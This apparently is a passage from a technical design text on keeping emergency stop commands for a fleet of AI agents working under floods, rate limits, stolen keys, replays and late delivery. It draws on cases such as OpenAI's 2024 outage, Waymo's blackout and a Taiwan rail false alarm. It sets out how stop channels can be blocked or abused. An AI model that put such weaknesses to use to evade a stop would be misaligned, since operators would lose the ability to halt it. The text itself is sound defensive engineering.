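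Private addresses and checks that take little compute can't help once the flood fills the connection itself. At 300 bytes each, 100,000 messages a second take up 240 megabits a second, more than twice the capacity of a 100-megabit line. Genuine stops then get lost before any gateway can examine them. The operator needs either a separate line for the control channel or an internet provider that discards the flood before it reaches the line.

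## Rate limits on override endpoints

Running checks in the right order protects the gateways from senders without keys, but a sender with an accepted key passes all of them. A supervising program stuck in a loop can send thousands of correctly signed commands a second, and so can an attacker who has stolen its key. Rate limits can contain such a sender, but a poorly designed limit can also block a genuine stop command.

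### The token bucket

Many rate limiters use a token bucket. The limiter adds $r$ tokens a second to the bucket, up to a maximum of $b$, and each request takes one token. When the bucket is empty, the limiter refuses requests or makes them wait.

Over any period of $t$ seconds, the limiter can hand out the tokens that were in the bucket at the start, at most $b$, and those it added since, at most $rt$. The number of requests it admits is therefore

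$$A(t) \le b + rt.$$

AWS's *Request throttling for the Amazon EC2 API* gives an example with $b = 100$ and $r = 20$ for EC2, Amazon's virtual machine rental service. A customer can make 100 calls at once and then 20 a second, so at most 1,300 in a minute. An empty bucket refills in 5 seconds if the customer makes no calls.

A simpler limiter counts requests in each calendar minute. If it allows 100 a minute and a sender uses them all in the first 10 seconds, the sender must wait 50 seconds to send anything else, including a stop command. With an empty token bucket that has the same average rate, the sender can send another request after 0.6 seconds, when a new token is added.

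### How a shared bucket blocks a stop

Suppose a gateway has one bucket for everyone and adds one token a second. An attacker with a stolen heartbeat key sends 100 messages a second, while a dispatcher's console retries a stop once a second. The attacker soon empties the bucket. After that, whichever request arrives first takes each new token. With 101 requests a second arriving in random order, the stop has a 1 in 101 chance of getting each token, so its mean wait is

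$$\frac{1}{1/101} = 101 \text{ seconds}.$$

Half of such stops wait more than 70 seconds, and about 1 in 20 waits more than 5 minutes. If each agent acts every 5 seconds, the fleet takes about 40,000 more actions in 101 seconds. If the attacker floods all three gateways and each has its own bucket, the last one accepts the stop after 185 seconds on average.

If the rate limiter adds a token every second and the console also retries every second, each retry may arrive just after the attacker has taken the new token, so the stop never gets through. Retrying ten times a second cuts the mean wait to 11 seconds, but the attacker can also send messages more often.

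A token bucket reserved for stop commands removes the wait, because the attacker's heartbeats take no tokens from it and it is full when the dispatcher's stop arrives. But if the stolen key can also sign stops, the attacker can empty a stop bucket that all senders share, so each key needs its own.

### Limits per key

Limits per network address are a poor substitute, because dispatchers may share an address with each other or with an infected machine, and an attacker may have thousands of addresses.

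As with the cache quotas, the gateway should count only verified messages that it hasn't already accepted. It should therefore apply the limit just after the authority check and before it records the message's identifier. A copy of a message that another gateway accepted can still use one token before a check of the shared store shows that it's a duplicate. The gateway should save that identifier locally so that further copies don't use any more tokens.

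Even if the limit for each key is reasonable, the combined traffic can exceed what a gateway can handle. Each gateway can fully process about 333 messages a second, but 100 senders, each allowed 30 a second, could send 3,000. This is unlikely unless they all run the same faulty software, which can happen after an update. A second limit, on the total number of routine commands, protects against this. Stop commands should not count towards it.

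RCAN, the robot protocol, sets limits by role. The following table is from its draft version 1.1, and the values are the same in version 1.2.

| Role | Commands a minute | Session length |
|---|---|---|
| Guest | 10 | 5 minutes |
| User | 100 | 1 hour |
| Leasee | 500 | 2 hours |
| Owner | 1,000 | 8 hours |
| Creator | Unlimited | Unlimited |

Linking the rate limit to the role causes trouble for programs that send many commands. If the fleet's gateways used this table, a supervising program that sends 20 commands a second, or 1,200 a minute, would exceed even an owner's limit. The operator might then give the program the creator role, which removes the limit but also lets the program override safety functions. An operator should set a key's rate limit and its authority separately.

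RCAN requires robots to apply these limits per role and per source, where the source is an address in the message. Its list of checks on a login token doesn't include comparing the token with that address. An attacker with one valid token could claim a new source in every message and get a new allowance each time, so an implementer should count messages by the identity in the token.

Both versions require messages with SAFETY priority to skip the rate limits and go ahead of all others. The sender sets this priority in a separate field, and the safety rules do not reserve it for stops. A robot that relied on this field would let a guest send any permitted command without a rate limit. The gateway should instead work out the priority from the verified command.

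RCAN's *ISO 10218-1:2025 Alignment* (2026) compares the protocol with an international safety standard for industrial robots. It forbids RCAN software to delay or queue a SAFETY message at all on its way to the robot's protective stop. This is the project's own reading of the standard, and taken literally it would rule out even a signature check. The requirement that a robot's stop endpoint respond within 500 milliseconds is easier to apply, though a response doesn't prove the robot has stopped.

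### Reserved capacity and a separate queue

A token gets a stop past the limiter, but the stop may still wait behind other commands. With 5,000 routine commands queued and 333 processed per second, the wait is about 15 seconds. Stops need their own queue, which the gateway empties first. They also need reserved memory and at least one reserved worker (a part of the program that handles one message at a time). Otherwise, routine commands waiting for a slow database could occupy every worker.

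Kubernetes, which many companies use to run programs across clusters of machines, has a system of this kind. Its API server receives the commands that start, stop and change those programs. An older setting caps the number of requests in progress, but *API Priority and Fairness* explains that this cap can't ensure the most important requests get through when traffic is heavy. Kubernetes (2020), which introduced the newer method, describes how a few broken machines or controlling programs can overload a busy cluster and turn a local fault into an outage of its control system.

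API Priority and Fairness sorts requests into priority levels, each with its own pool of capacity. Within a level, it groups requests by source and takes them from several queues in turn, which can keep one faulty program from using up the capacity the others need.

Requests at the "exempt" level skip these controls and always start immediately. According to Kubernetes, this level by default covers a group of administrators called system:masters, while commands typed by ordinary users go to a catch-all level. A dispatcher with an ordinary account who tried to stop agents by typing commands to a busy cluster would therefore have to wait like other ordinary users.

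Adding the dispatcher to system:masters would solve this but would also give it unrestricted control of the cluster. An operator can instead write a rule that assigns selected requests, such as deletions by the program that carries out stops, to the exempt level. Exempt requests still depend on a working server, because all levels share its processor and memory. A stop service on its own machine doesn't depend on that server.

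### Merging repeated stops

In an emergency, many senders may issue the same stop. Suppose each of the 2,000 agents has a monitoring program that can stop the fleet, and all the programs detect a data leak at once. The first valid stop halts the agents. If the gateway still handled every message as a separate job, with its own disk write, it would need 6 seconds to process them all.

The gateway can merge them as follows:

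1. It halts the agents on the first valid stop.
2. It adds each later stop to its list in memory, without halting anything again.
3. Every 50 milliseconds, it writes all the new entries to disk in one operation.
4. It acknowledges every stop it has written, because senders that get no reply will keep retrying.

The gateway still has to check 2,000 signatures, which takes about 0.2 seconds on one core.

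The gateway should merge a new stop only with one that is still in force. If it ignored every stop within 10 seconds of the last one, it would miss a stop sent just after a resume. It must also keep stops with different targets separate. If it discards a stop for agent 12 because a fleet stop already covers that agent, clearing the fleet stop will restart agent 12.

Merging also makes it practical to resume the fleet. A resume has to name the stop it clears, and nobody should have to list 2,000 identifiers. The gateway can group the monitoring programs' stops under one incident number and change that number whenever another stop arrives, so that a resume fails if it was signed before the latest stop. Stops from people should stay separate, since two dispatchers may have different reasons for stopping the fleet. Merging makes a flood of stops less work to process, but it doesn't settle whether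 the gateway should ever refuse a sender that abuses stops.

### Limits on resumes and configuration

A limit on the number of resume messages does little against a stolen key, because one message can restart 2,000 agents. It is better to limit the number of agents released. AWS limits EC2 launches this way, so a call that starts 250 machines uses 250 tokens.

Suppose each gateway may release 50 agents at once and then 2 a second. It takes about 5 minutes to release all 667 of its agents:

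$$\frac{667 - 50}{2} \approx 309 \text{ seconds}.$$

If the resume was a mistake or an attack, only about a quarter of the agents are running after the first minute, and a new stop cancels the rest of the release. The gateway can limit increases to spending limits in a similar way, taking a token for every dollar added. For configuration changes, a bucket of three tokens that gains one a minute is enough for people and prevents a faulty program from rewriting the settings hundreds of times.

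A stop command should always use one token, however many agents it halts. If it used one token per agent, the limiter would be more likely to reject a fleet-wide stop than any other command.

### Retries with a random delay

AWS advises clients to wait longer after each failed call, up to a maximum delay and a maximum number of retries. It also suggests jitter, a random variation in the delay that prevents clients from all retrying at once. This suits routine commands, but a console that quits retrying a stop command leaves the agents running, and one that waits 30 seconds between attempts may still be waiting when the channel recovers.

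A dispatcher's console should therefore keep retrying until it gets an acknowledgement, waiting a random time between half a second and one second before each retry. The gap never exceeds the one second that the gateways allow for when they restart. Twenty consoles would send each gateway about 27 messages a second, which it can easily handle.

The 2,000 monitoring programs can't do the same. If each retried every second, they would send six times what a gateway can fully process. They should double their maximum delay after each attempt, from 1 second up to 30, and wait a random time up to that maximum. Once the maximum reaches 30 seconds, the average wait is 15 seconds and the programs together send about 133 messages a second. They should also stop retrying as soon as they detect that the fleet has stopped.

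### Lockouts and expired sessions

Login systems often lock an account after several wrong passwords. If five wrong attempts lock a dispatcher's account for 30 minutes, anyone who knows the username can keep the dispatcher out with 240 attempts a day. This takes far fewer requests than a flooding attack, and ordinary traffic monitoring may not detect it.

A lockout should apply only to resumes and other commands that permit something. The console can have a separate key that signs only stops, so the stop button works even when the screen is locked. Someone who gets to the locked console could then cause a false stop but couldn't restart the agents.

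An expired session can block a stop command just as a lockout can. In versions 1.1 and 1.2, RCAN requires users to renew their sessions explicitly, and messages with SAFETY priority skip the rate limits but still need a valid login token. A user who logged in 61 minutes ago and forgot to renew would have to log in again before sending a stop. The console should renew the session well before it expires and warn the user if it can't.

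### When the cloud provider slows the stop

A gateway may accept a stop immediately but take longer to carry it out. It can refuse the agents' calls to the model by itself, which takes effect at once. To shut down the machines the agents run on, it has to call the cloud provider, which has its own rate limits. If the provider allows $b$ terminations at once and $r$ a second after that, stopping $N$ machines takes

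$$T = \frac{N - b}{r} \text{ seconds}$$

when $N$ is greater than $b$ and the bucket starts full.

Amazon limits both the number of machines affected and the number of calls. It lists the same figures in its documentation for its European and Chinese clouds, though limits may vary by Region (a group of data centres).

| Call | Machines | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Terminate | 1,000, then 20 a second | 100, then 5 a second |
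| Stop | 1,000, then 20 a second | 50, then 5 a second |
| Start | 1,000, then 2 a second | 5, then 2 a second |

If each of the 2,000 agents has its own machine, terminating them all takes

$$\frac{2{,}000 - 1{,}000}{20} = 50 \text{ seconds}.$$

This requires calls that each cover many machines. Software that makes a separate call for each one runs into the other limit and needs

$$\frac{2{,}000 - 100}{5} = 380 \text{ seconds}.$$

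If the gateway did nothing else to halt the agents, they would take about 5,000 more actions in the first case and 72,000 in the second. A single call for all 2,000 machines would presumably fail because the bucket never holds that many tokens, so the software should send one call for 1,000 machines and then one call for 20 more every second.

Restarting the machines takes at least 500 seconds. Amazon thus limits starts more tightly than stops, as a control channel should, but it gives performance and fair use as its reasons.

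The limits apply to each account in each Region, so an operator can avoid the wait by keeping no more than 1,000 machines per account in each Region. The operator can also ask for higher limits. AWS recommends raising the refill rate before the bucket size, which suits steady traffic but not a rare fleet stop. Tripling the refill rate would still leave a wait of 17 seconds, whereas doubling the bucket size would remove it.

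Everything in an account shares these buckets, because AWS counts each user's requests against the account. If a faulty or hostile agent could send 100 terminate calls a second, an operator who retried once a second would wait about 20 seconds for each call to succeed. The agents should therefore have no credentials for the account that runs their machines. Moving the agents into containers doesn't avoid the problem, since AWS has burst and sustained limits for its container service too.

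### OpenAI's outage of December 2024

On 11 December 2024, an overload prevented OpenAI's engineers from removing the new monitoring service that had caused it, according to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*. The company runs its services on hundreds of Kubernetes clusters. It had installed the monitoring service that afternoon, and a configuration error made every machine in each cluster send resource-intensive requests to the Kubernetes API servers.

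As the cluster grew, each request took more work to process and more machines sent requests. If both increased in proportion to the cluster's size, a cluster ten times larger had about 100 times the load. This helps explain why a test on a smaller cluster had found no problem.

The engineers identified the cause at 3:16 p.m., within minutes of the first alert. They had to delete the monitoring service to fix it, but the API servers they needed for that were too overloaded to respond. The first cluster recovered 80 minutes after the diagnosis, and the last at 7:38 p.m. ChatGPT and OpenAI's other services failed too, because their programs used the same control system to find each other on the network.

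To regain control, the engineers shrank the clusters, added API server capacity and blocked network access to the administrative interfaces. A similar block on the fleet's control channel could also cut off the dispatchers, so the fleet's operator should prepare a block in advance that leaves the dispatchers' consoles connected.

OpenAI promised "break-glass" mechanisms that would let engineers reach the API servers in any circumstances. It also planned to add dynamic rate limiters for the resources that clusters need at start-up, make its services less dependent on the control system, test deliberately bad changes, and roll out changes in phases while monitoring the control system. In its account, OpenAI doesn't mention the exempt level in Kubernetes, which would have helped only if the API servers still had enough processing time and memory to respond.

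OpenAI states that the outage was not a security incident, but a similar mistake could block the fleet's control channel as completely as an attack. If an update made each of the 2,000 agents report to the gateways ten times a second, the gateways would receive 20,000 messages a second, twenty times what they can process. Status reports should therefore use a different endpoint from stop commands, on different machines.

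### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

In San Francisco a year later, it was machines that sent too many messages to people. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city and darkened many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in these requests created a backlog.

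Each vehicle waits until somebody answers its request. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that requests began to rise well above normal at about 5 p.m. and that it suspended service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these stops, the vehicle eventually drove on by itself. Not all the stops were at dark signals. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, seems to have counted stops as vehicles when it reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

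The fleet of 2,000 agents could build a similar backlog of approval requests. If 200 requests arrive each minute and the staff can answer 100, 3,000 will be waiting after half an hour, and a new one will take another half hour to reach the front.

Waymo had a separate hotline for emergency services, but it was slow as well. City dispatchers spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on 31 calls to it, mostly on hold, according to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). One call lasted 53 minutes. A stalled Waymo vehicle blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. According to SFCTA, Waymo told a city hearing in March that the surge in requests from its vehicles had also delayed answers on the hotline. This suggests that Waymo gave the hotline its own number but reserved too few staff for it.

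Waymo gave its vehicles more information about power cuts so that they request confirmation less often. It also added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark a whole area as blacked out. Marking an area works like merging stops because one change of state replaces many separate answers. By the March hearing, Waymo had also increased training for hotline staff and begun sorting operational problems by priority. It declined to disclose how many remote operators it has per vehicle or when it would add capacity.

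Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to ensure that companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026). Backup staff cost more than Waymo's blackout marker, but they can also handle emergencies that nobody planned for.

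A power cut caused that backlog, but an attacker could create a similar one in the fleet by giving the agents work that needs approval, without touching the control channel. Each agent should therefore have a limit on its open approval requests, and the operator should keep at least one dispatcher free to send stops.

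## Whether an emergency stop may ever be refused

A gateway can handle a flood of stop commands by merging the repeats, but a sender who misuses the stop can still halt the fleet again after every resume. The operator has to decide whether the gateway may ever ignore such a sender. Safety engineers have a strict rule against refusing stops. The rule comes from machines whose stop button only people nearby could press. Several real cases show what can happen when strangers can trigger a stop from a distance.

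### The case for obeying every stop

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), usually called ISO 13850, is the international standard for emergency stops. It requires the stop to be available at all times and to override every other function of the machine, as long as this doesn't impair protective functions such as releasing trapped people. A single human action must trigger the stop, which then stays latched until a person resets it.

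The standard also requires the button to be designed so that nobody has to consider the effects before pressing it. A worker who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a roller should be able to press it at once. If a gateway sometimes refuses stops, the dispatcher can no longer be sure that a stop will work and has to plan what to try next.

ISO 13850 addresses false stops in a clause on preventing people from pressing the button unintentionally, and it defines a protective shroud for this purpose. The shroud makes a mistaken press less likely, but every press still stops the machine.

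Industrial security standards allow for the same principle. IEC 62443-3-3 (IEC, 2013), which covers industrial control systems, puts "support of essential functions" first among its constraints on security measures, ahead of the requirements for authentication. Broadly, a security measure should not prevent the system from doing what safety depends on. According to a summary of *IEC 62443-4-2*, the companion standard for components, authentication must not hinder the response to a local emergency. A European draft amendment, *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), would revise the companion standard's clause on essential functions, so the details may change.

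RCAN extends the principle to commands sent over a network. It requires robots to obey any stop command that is at most 10 seconds old and comes from an identified source, even if they have already received a command with the same identifier. They log the repetition.

These rules make practical sense because checks tend to fail in the same conditions that cause emergencies. A failing network delays messages until they look stale, and a power cut can leave a gateway with the wrong time. A dispatcher who sends a fleet stop twice a year may discover only then that a key has expired.

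But someone who wants to press the emergency stop button on a factory machine usually has to get into the building, where colleagues can see who pressed it. An override endpoint has no physical barrier, so authentication has to restrict access instead.

### False stops on railways and cranes

Late on 5 April 2026, the control centre of Taiwan's high-speed railway received an emergency alarm that seemed to come from a maintenance radio. 張 (2026) summarises the October indictment in *男大生入侵高鐵無線電系統！發緊急訊號釀3列車急煞 檢起訴求刑2年*. The centre's computer automatically forwarded the alarm to the drivers of nearby trains, who braked by hand. Three trains in service and one empty train stopped, with a combined delay of 48 minutes. *Student indicted over false alarm that halted high-speed rail trains* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) also reports that four trains stopped.

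Prosecutors allege that a 23-year-old student sent the alarm from a radio that carried the railway's network parameters, and that he acted out of curiosity about radio technology. They want a two-year sentence. They also charged a 20-year-old who allegedly supplied the radio and the parameters.

The student allegedly impersonated a genuine radio and created a new alarm, so a timestamp window or a cache of identifiers would not have caught it. In Domino Theory's *Taiwan High Speed Rail Breach Reveals Critical Infrastructure Vulnerabilities*, research fellow Crystal Tu thinks he probably obtained the parameters and did not have to break any encryption. She mainly blames weak control of devices and poor operational discipline for the breach.

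OffSeq's *A primer on TETRA mission-critical radio network authentication flaws* (2026) relays a more technical explanation from the security firm Midnight Blue. TETRA, the type of digital radio the railway uses, authenticates a radio when it joins the network but not each message afterwards. Signing every alarm would fill that gap, provided the signing keys stayed in the genuine radios.

The railway stopped first and investigated later, as the rule for machines would require. According to Shan (2026), in *Student who allegedly disrupted rail network on bail*, normal service resumed 20 minutes after the alarm, once staff had finished their inspections. The control centre later called the sender, who gave contradictory answers and ended the conversation.

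SETN's *男大生駭無線電害高鐵急停 鐵道局調查結果「抓出3缺失」高鐵：已改善* reports that Taiwan's Railway Bureau then required improvements to radio monitoring, identifiers and device management. The bureau confirmed that the company had made them. The company also added a cryptographic identity check and a system that detects radios registering from unexpected places. These measures make an alarm harder to fake, but they don't let the control centre ignore one.

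American freight trains have a similar weakness in their brakes. A device on the last wagon sends status data to the locomotive by radio and can apply the rear brakes on command, as SecurityWeek explains. *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol* (2025), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes the flaw, CVE-2025-1727. The radio link relies on a checksum, which detects accidental errors but not forgeries, so an attacker within radio range could stop a train suddenly or make its brakes fail.

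CISA had received no reports of public exploitation of the flaw. Siemens, one of the affected manufacturers, plans no software fix because the weakness is in the protocol. The American railroads' association is working on replacement equipment. A link that accepts every brake command doesn't even ensure that a genuine one works, since forged commands could disable the brakes the driver needs.

In January 2019, the security company Trend Micro published a study of radio remote controls for industrial machinery (Trend Micro, 2019). It covered controls from the seven most commonly deployed vendors, used on cranes, drills and mining machines, according to Help Net Security's *Radio frequency remote controller weaknesses have serious safety implications*. Trend Micro's summary, *A Security Analysis of Radio Remote Controllers for Industrial Applications*, reports that the researchers took control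 of tower cranes, industrial cranes and mobile hoists at working sites. The attacks they describe include replay and misuse of the emergency stop, which can keep a machine from working.

The researchers could also switch a machine on after its operator had issued an emergency stop. This is the more dangerous result, because a machine that obeys every stop is still unsafe if a stranger can restart it. The remote controls had safety features such as pairing and passcodes, but these were designed to prevent accidents, not attacks, and the controls were less secure than garage-door remotes. A strict check on start commands would have removed the worst danger without making the stop harder to use.

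### An emergency line that has to take every call

American mobile networks must pass every 911 call to an emergency call centre, even from a phone with no valid subscription. In *9-1-1 DDoS*, Guri, Mirsky and Elovici (2016) simulated what would happen if malware on mobile phones called 911 repeatedly and hid the phones' identities. Based on a 2008 survey, their model of North Carolina had 188 call centres with 775 call-taker positions. They assumed that a call taker needs about six seconds to recognise a fake call and that 85% of blocked genuine callers try again.

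| Infected phones | Area | Genuine callers who gave up |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | North Carolina | About 20% on landlines and 50% on mobiles |
| 50,000 | North Carolina | Nearly 90% on mobiles |
| 200,000 | United States | 33% of all callers |

Six thousand phones are less than 0.1% of the state's population. A single call from each takes up

$$\frac{6{,}000 \times 6}{775} \approx 46 \text{ seconds}$$

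of every call taker's time, and the phones can then call again. Genuine callers add to the load by redialling. The results depend on old data and on the six-second estimate, so they indicate how serious the problem is but don't predict exact numbers.

Each possible remedy has a drawback. Refusing calls from phones without a subscription would cut off people who depend on those phones. Blocking an infected phone would prevent its owner from getting help in a real emergency. Call centres could answer callers with reliable identities first, but this needs a long queue, and most centres have few spare lines. In the simulation, a limit inside the phone worked better than such a queue because it kept the false calls out of the network.

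A flood of calls can also be genuine. Guri and colleagues note that so many people dialled 911 during the attacks of 11 September 2001 that they overloaded New York's telephone network. A rule that refused callers whenever traffic rose would have wrongly refused genuine callers that day.

The 911 system is vulnerable because each call may be about a different emergency, so somebody has to listen to all of them. Nobody has to attend to a second stop for a fleet that has already stopped, and if stops have separate capacity, it doesn't delay other messages. Blocking is a problem in both systems, though. If the gateway blocks a dispatcher's key because an attacker is misusing it, the dispatcher can't send a stop either.

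### When a doubtful stop is worth obeying

The earlier rule for doubtful commands also shows how much false alarm an operator should tolerate. Let $F$ be the cost of a false stop (a sum of money here, not the allowance for fast clocks) and $M$ the cost of a missed one. The gateway should obey a doubtful stop if the probability $p$ that it is genuine satisfies

$$p > \frac{F}{F + M}.$$

Suppose a false stop leaves the fleet idle for two hours and costs \$50,000, while a missed one costs \$5 million. The threshold is

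$$\frac{50{,}000}{50{,}000 + 5{,}000{,}000} \approx 1\%.$$

A missed stop can do far more harm than a false one, so the gateway should obey doubtful stops even if 99 out of 100 are false. For a robot that carries blood to an operating theatre, a false stop might do as much harm as a missed one, in which case the gateway should obey a doubtful stop only if it is at least 50% likely to be genuine.

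A low threshold can still be expensive. If two genuine but doubtful stops arrive in a year, the rule requires the gateway to accept up to 200 false ones, which cost \$10 million. The operator would save most of that by improving authentication so that fewer stops are doubtful.

Two hundred false stops a year is also nearly four a week. Staff who see that many will probably start resuming the fleet without investigating, or disconnect the stop. The false stops then cause real ones to be missed, a harm that $F$ leaves out.

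The rule does not cover stops with invalid signatures. When 100,000 forgeries arrive every second, the chance that a given invalid stop came from a dispatcher is far below 1%, so the gateway should refuse them all. A dispatcher whose key has stopped working needs another way to stop the agents, because the gateway can't distinguish that dispatcher's stop from a forgery.

### Harm grows with the number of restarts

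While a latched stop is in force, further stops change nothing. An attacker who sends 10,000 of them causes one halt, and the operator pays the \$50,000 once. The next loss comes only after somebody has resumed the fleet. If each halt costs $F$, the total harm after $n$ cycles of stop and resume is about

$$H = nF,$$

regardless of how many messages the attacker sends.

The operator can therefore do more to limit the harm when resuming the agents than when receiving a stop. Suppose an attacker with a stolen stop key halts the fleet at 9:00. The staff find nothing wrong and resume the agents at 11:00, but the attacker halts them again at 11:01. Refusing the second stop would be risky, because it might be genuine. The staff should have called the key's owner before resuming the agents. If the owner had not sent the first stop, the staff could have issued a new key, revoked the old one and then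 resumed the agents.

After that, the attacker's stops fail authentication like any other forgery. The gateway doesn't need a rule against senders who stop the fleet too often, and the dispatcher always has a key that works.

If the staff can't find out how the attacker is sending stops, the worst outcome is that the fleet stays idle. Idling costs \$25,000 an hour, or \$600,000 a day, so after about eight days it has cost as much as one missed stop. The operator has that long to set up a separate stop channel before it becomes tempting to run the fleet without the compromised one.

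### RCAN's exemption for repeated stops

RCAN requires robots to obey a fresh stop even if they have already seen its identifier, which lets an attacker cause an extra halt. Suppose someone stops a robot by accident and clears the stop four seconds later, and an attacker resends the recorded stop eight seconds after the original. RCAN's pages on replay and on delivery seem to give different results in this case.

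| Time | Message | Under the replay rules | Under the delivery rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Stop | Robot halts | Robot halts |
| 4 s | Resume | Robot may move | Robot may move |
| 8 s | Copy of the stop | Robot halts again | Robot acknowledges the copy and keeps moving |

The extra halt can happen only if somebody resumes the robot within 10 seconds, or slightly longer if the clocks differ. This would hardly ever happen in the fleet of 2,000 agents, because a resume needs a challenge and a human decision, and the recording would normally have expired by then. It is more likely with a robot on a local network, whose operator can clear an accidental stop almost immediately.

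The result in the last column comes from RCAN's rule for retries. A receiver that has already recorded a stop's identifier must resend its acknowledgement "without reprocessing". This works only if the robot is still halted. Suppose a dispatcher's stop works but its acknowledgement gets lost, and a colleague then resumes the robot. The dispatcher's console retries the stop and receives an acknowledgement, so the dispatcher believes the robot has halted while it is moving.

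The delivery page also contradicts itself on how long the robot should keep the identifier. It first says to delete it as soon as the sender confirms receipt of the acknowledgement, but elsewhere says to keep it for the whole replay window. If the robot deletes it early, the copy at 8 seconds looks like a new stop.

The example refusal message on RCAN's delivery page gives a repeated identifier as the reason, and a sender that receives a refusal must not retry the message. The replay rules forbid this refusal in response to a fresh stop, but a developer who worked only from the delivery page could build a console that stops resending the command during an emergency.

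RCAN's robots do need the exemption, because their early replay check lets a forger put a genuine stop's identifier in the cache, and the robot then refuses the genuine stop as a replay. A gateway avoids this problem if it records a stop's identifier only after verifying the stop and halting the agents, because any identifier on record then belongs to a stop that has already worked.

Such a gateway can do without the exemption if it compares each repeated stop with its list of stops in force:

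- If the stop is still in force, the gateway halts any agent that is somehow still running and acknowledges the message.
- If a resume has cleared that particular stop, the gateway leaves the agents running, alerts the staff and tells the console who cleared it.
- If the gateway can't tell, it halts the agents.

Leaving the agents running could be a mistake if a faulty console has put an old identifier on a new stop. The mistake would be brief, because the dispatcher immediately sees on the console that the fleet is running and can press the button again. A refusal that the sender learns about within seconds costs far less than a stop that silently fails, which costs \$5 million.

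### Stops that arrive late

RCAN requires robots to reject a stop that is more than 10 seconds old, to prevent confusion when the network delivers it very late. The fleet's 10-second window would also reject it. This is too strict for stops. If a stop arrives after 11 seconds and no gateway has seen it before, somebody wanted the agents to halt 11 seconds ago, and there is no sign that they have changed their mind.

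The console's retries often make up for a late message, since each one has a new timestamp. But if the dispatcher's connection fails just after the first attempt, the late copy is the only stop that arrives. Its chance of being genuine is well above 1%, so the gateway should obey it, then show the staff how old it is and ask them to confirm the stop.

A late stop can cause the confusion that RCAN is meant to prevent if somebody has resumed the agents since it was sent. The gateway can check which stops the resume cleared. If a different dispatcher resumed the fleet after a different problem, the late stop still applies. If the dispatcher who sent the stop has since solved the problem, the console should list the unacknowledged stop in the resume, so that the gateway treats it as cleared if it arrives later.

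Obeying late stops requires a longer memory. The gateway normally deletes identifiers after about 14 seconds, so an old recording would look like a stop that it had never seen. It should keep the identifiers of stops for much longer. If one message in a thousand is a stop, this takes

$$4{,}320 \times 40 \text{ bytes} \approx 173 \text{ kilobytes a day},$$

or 63 megabytes a year, so the gateway can keep them for as long as it trusts the key.

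An attacker who has intercepted a stop can still save it and use it for one false halt. Few stops can be used this way, because the stop must never have reached a gateway or been listed in a resume. An age limit reduces the number further. One hour is reasonable for the fleet, since staff have normally noticed a failed stop by then. An older stop should raise an alarm for a person to judge, because a stop signed days ago probably has nothing to do with what the agents are doing now.

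| Stop message | What the gateway does |
|---|---|
| Valid signature, new identifier, up to 10 s old | Halts the agents |
| Valid signature, new identifier, 10 s to 1 hour old | Halts the agents and asks the staff to confirm |
| Valid signature, new identifier, over 1 hour old | Alerts the staff |
| Valid signature, timestamp too far ahead | Halts the agents and asks the staff to check both clocks |
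| Valid signature, repeated identifier | Acts according to whether a resume has cleared that stop |
| Valid signature, but no way to check whether the key is revoked | Halts the agents and asks the staff to confirm |
| Invalid signature or revoked key | Refuses the message |

### A stop outside the network

A stop that doesn't use the network avoids most of this conflict. Nobody can replay old messages to a wall switch or flood it with new ones, and somebody has to walk up to it to cause a false stop. For the fleet, the switch could cut the agents' network connections and leave the gateways and their logs running. If the agents run on rented machines in another company's data centre, the nearest equivalent is a separate administrative account that staff can reach over a different connection.

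The local stop must take priority over the network, as RCAN requires for robots. Otherwise, an attacker could restart a machine by replaying a recorded resume command while someone is standing next to it.

A second way to stop the agents also lowers the cost of refusing a doubtful message. If a guard can reach the switch within a few minutes, a refused network stop might cost \$500,000 instead of \$5 million. The threshold then rises to

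$$\frac{50{,}000}{550{,}000} \approx 9\%,$$

so the gateway can afford to be stricter. This works only if the switch is close to someone at all hours and they know when to use it. ISO adds a caution that applies to software agents too. An emergency stop is no substitute for other safeguards, so an operator with a reliable switch still has to limit what the agents can do.

### Graded stops

ISO lets designers choose how fast a machine slows down and in what order its parts shut down, so that the stop does not create new hazards. A gateway can go further and respond to a doubtful stop command with a milder measure, such as holding all payments and outgoing messages but letting the agents continue reading and calculating while it contacts the sender.

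Suppose this partial stop costs $G =$ \$5,000 if the message was false. If the message was genuine, harm of $R =$ \$500,000 still gets through. The average cost is

$$(1-p)G + pR.$$

Comparing this with the cost of refusing and the cost of a full stop gives two thresholds. The partial stop is better than refusing when

$$p > \frac{G}{G + M - R} = \frac{5{,}000}{4{,}505{,}000} \approx 0.1\%,$$

and a full stop is better than a partial one when

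$$p > \frac{F - G}{F - G + R} = \frac{45{,}000}{545{,}000} \approx 8\%.$$

With these figures, the gateway should use the partial stop when the message has a 0.1% to 8% chance of being genuine. A late stop message with a valid signature would usually have a higher chance and should halt the fleet completely.

An attacker might make genuine stops look doubtful, for example by delaying them, to get the milder response. The gateway should therefore move to a full stop if nobody has determined within a short time, such as 30 seconds, whether the stop is genuine. Graded stops also suit only systems whose harmful actions are easy to separate from harmless ones. If an agent may run any program on a server, for example, the gateway can safely leave few of its actions enabled.

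### One person to stop, two to resume

ISO requires a single human action for a stop, but an operator can require more than that for a restart. If two dispatchers must each sign a resume, an attacker with one stolen key can halt the fleet but can't restart it. Requiring a second signature also gives staff a reason to find out who sent the stop before they clear it.

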